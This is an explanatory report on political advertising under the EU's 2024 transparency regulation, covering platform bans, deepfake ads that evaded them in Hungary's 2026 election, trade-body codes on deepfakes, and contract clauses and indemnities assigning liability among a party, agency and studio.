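Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before Regulation 2024/900 took full effect. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) gives the company's reasons: the law's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to millions of ads, dependable data was lacking on every local election in 27 countries, and technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025 and stopped delivering such ads on 6 October. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) puts more weight on the limits on targeting, which Meta thought would make its ads work poorly for both advertisers and users, though politicians may still post without paying.

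The most detailed reply came from Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*. It argued that a ban removes honest advertisers, who are easy to identify, and leaves evaders with less competition and no verification. Charities would lose a way to raise money and agencies would lose business. The group also blamed the EU for combining transparency rules, which Meta could have accepted, with targeting rules that made the definition of "political" matter far more. It wanted the EU to punish platforms that ban political ads but still carry them, and to be lenient with platforms that allow the ads and make an honest effort.

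Sifaoui (2025), in *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, is less inclined to see a standoff. Sifaoui argues that leaving was the rational choice for now, because ad systems built to predict who will respond to an ad were never designed to produce records a regulator could check. Sifaoui also reports that other platforms quietly tightened their political ad rules, in some cases beyond the EU.

### The test in Hungary

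Hungary's April 2026 election was the first serious test. The ruling party, Fidesz, had the most to lose from a ban on political advertising. Fidesz and its allies paid for 87% of Hungary's political advertising on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), a paper by the Budapest research institute Political Capital.

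Most, but not all, political ads disappeared after the ban. *The Houdini Ads*, by Krekó and Molnár, describes how a pro-government group called the National Resistance Movement ran 94 Meta ads for nine AI-generated videos between October and mid-February. One deepfake showed the opposition leader Péter Magyar in a straitjacket, speaking incoherently. Meta eventually labelled 89 of the 94 as political, but by then the group had spent at least €148,000 on them. The most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people. Similar videos without paid promotion had between 14,000 and 57,000 views.

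Named politicians also evaded Meta's ban on political ads. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 Fidesz candidates did so in January alone.

Removing an ad often achieved little. *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, examined a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), which ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta classified all of the ads as political and kept removing them, but in 96% of cases the page relaunched the same material the day the previous ad ended or the day after. Meta acted against each ad but apparently never connected them. Google removed none of the 15 ads that the researchers reported to it.

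Most of this evidence comes from Political Capital's researchers, who are openly critical of Fidesz, though anyone can check the Facebook ads in Meta's public library. The library did not show AI labels or who operated a page, so an outsider could not tell whether anyone had declared the use of AI or which firm was behind it.

Opinions differ on whether the ban did harm. Who Targets Me had predicted that algorithms and paid influencers would still spread Fidesz's message. Fidesz lost heavily, and its supporter networks were a modest substitute for advertising. Journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking outlet, judged the ban positive on balance, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Viewing figures support that judgement, since a fake that nobody could pay to promote reached far fewer people. But voters and investigators also lost the verified name that used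 to accompany a paid ad.

### Tracing a clip that nobody paid to promote

If the party in the example were in an EU country, its agency could no longer openly buy ad space for the clip on Google or Meta. The party could still post the clip on its own page, where it would be clear that the party was responsible.

The agency could instead post the clip on a page that it runs under another name. The law would still require it to label the clip, but it would not face the identity checks that Meta applies to people who buy political ads, because the page would not be buying any. Without a "Paid for by" line, a spending figure or a library entry, the rival could not tell which agency's records to request.

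Fake accounts make that harder still. Journalists at the news site Telex found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles boosting Fidesz politicians' posts, according to Political Capital. If an agency ran such a network, its fee would appear in its own accounts but not on the platform. Paid ads that evade the ban are also hard to find, because Google filed some of Fidesz's recruitment ads under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles".

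### What trade bodies can do to a member

The AAPC, the trade body for American consultants, has the strictest rule on deepfakes of any organisation in this field. In April 2023 its board unanimously agreed to treat them as a breach of its code of ethics (AAPC, 2023), and it published the policy in May. AAPC's *Policy Statement on Generative AI* (2023) covers realistic synthetic media that is "intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions" about a candidate, party or issue, and exempts satire. Labelling the media as AI-generated is a defence under most American state laws but not under the code, so a consultant can obey the law and still break the code.

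Members promise in AAPC's code to refrain from false attacks on an opponent and to do everything in their power "to prevent others from using such tactics". That should cover a studio they hire. They also promise to keep clients' confidences, which gives an agency a reason not to reveal who ordered a clip.

The penalties run from a reprimand to the loss of awards or membership. AAPC's complaints page describes the process as confidential and the association as "not an investigative body". Complainants have 180 days to file. Only members are subject to the process, and consultants can work without joining. AAPC (2024) condemned the fake Biden robocall "if these facts are verified" but announced no sanction and did not say whether Steve Kramer was a member.

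The statement also barred deepfake ads from the association's awards, but a judge of the 2026 awards reported entries with fabricated video of opponents. Some people in the trade either did not know the rule or did not expect it to matter.

The AAPC's October 2025 Deepfake Law Compliance Guide is about staying within the law. AAPC's invitation to the launch webinar, *Your Roadmap to Deepfake Law Compliance Starts Here* (2025), lists "How liability extends to consultants and vendors" among the topics, a useful warning for agencies that think only their clients can be sued. Anyone can read a summary of the guide, but AAPC says the state-by-state chart of penalties is for members. The guide is advice, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. It covered 26 states, and MultiState counted 31 with deepfake laws by July 2026.

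In March 2025, the European Association of Communications Agencies (EACA) published a guide for its members, *Political Advertising Regulation* (2025). It advises agencies to make sure that their contracts with sponsors meet the transparency rules, but it is for information only and carries no sanction. Relying on the guide alone would leave an agency underprepared, because it does not mention AI-made content and puts the maximum fine at no less than 4% of turnover, whereas the regulation sets 6%.

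During India's 2024 election, AI companies including Dubverse and Divyendra Singh Jadoun's Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions released an "Ethical AI Coalition Manifesto". Majumdar quotes it as pledging that AI would not be "used to manipulate elections", but mentions no penalty for breaking the pledge and no political consultancy among the signatories. The companies that signed are the ones most likely to refuse manipulative work, and clients they turn down can hire another company.

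### Clauses for the party and the agency

A contract can impose duties that no platform or trade body does. Five kinds of clause would have changed the running example:

- *Disclosure of AI use.* Before the party approves anything, the agency must say whether it or a supplier will use AI, with which tool, and whether a real person's face or voice will appear.
- *Approval records.* Both sides keep the script, the finished file, and the name of whoever approved each of them.
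- *Warranty.* The agency promises that certain facts are true, for example that every quotation is genuine and that the ad carries the labels the law requires.
- *Indemnity.* One side promises to cover the other's losses from a breach.
- *Limits on subcontracting.* The agency may hire a studio only with the party's written consent, and the studio must accept the same terms.

The second clause is probably the most valuable, because a party that had to approve the finished file would have seen its rival speaking the invented lines.

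Some parties will resist the first clause for the rational but bad reason that, in Minnesota, a written notice from the agency would be excellent proof that the sponsor knew about the deepfake. In Brazil, the same notice would help a party that has to explain to a judge how it used AI. Wherever it operates, a party is worst off if it receives the notice and ignores it.

### Who bears a $10,000 fine

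Suppose the race is in Utah, where the maximum fine is $1,000 per violation. The agency posts the unlabelled clip ten times, and a court counts each post as a violation and fines the party, as sponsor, $10,000.

Without an indemnity, the party pays. It could sue the agency for careless work, but the agency would reply that the party approved the script and never asked for a label. The lawsuit could easily cost more than $10,000.

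If the agency has indemnified the party, the party still pays the court, and the agency then repays the party. The agency kept $42,000 after paying the studio, so repaying the $10,000 would leave it with $32,000. If the studio had given the agency a matching indemnity, the studio would owe the full $10,000 for a job that paid $8,000.

| Contract terms | Party's final cost | Agency's final cost | Studio's final cost |
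|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agency indemnifies party | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Agency indemnifies party, and studio indemnifies agency | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Agency indemnifies party but is insolvent | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

The figures leave out legal fees, which a good clause would also cover. An indemnity may have a cap, and the party can recover only what the firm is able to pay. Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to cover a penalty for deliberate wrongdoing. Utah's rule applies even if the party didn't know that the clip was an unlabelled fake, so the party has a reasonable chance of recovering the money if it was merely careless. If it did know, it may recover nothing.

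Agencies' own standard terms may require the client to cover claims over material it supplied or approved. The two promises can conflict. The missing label was the agency's mistake, so the party might recover the fine from the agency. But the party approved the false words, so it might then have to cover the agency's losses if the rival sued for defamation. A careful contract assigns each kind of loss separately.

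### Why criminal liability stays put

An indemnity is a private contract and does not bind the state. If Florida prosecuted the person named in the ad's imprint, that person would face the conviction and any jail term whatever the agency had signed. The agency could at most offer to repay a criminal fine, and a court would probably not enforce that promise if the crime was deliberate, because the offender would then pay nothing.

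Putting such a promise in writing could make matters worse, because a clause in which the agency agrees to cover "any fine arising from the deepfake" would help a prosecutor show that both sides had planned a deepfake. In Minnesota, contracting to disseminate a deepfake can itself be the offence, and the agreement would be the main evidence of it.

A contract mainly helps the defence by showing what the party tried to prevent. An Indian candidate could point to a clause forbidding deepfakes to show that the agency acted against orders, and a South Korean party could cite one as a sign of due care. Either defence would soon fail if the party had received the finished clip and let it run.
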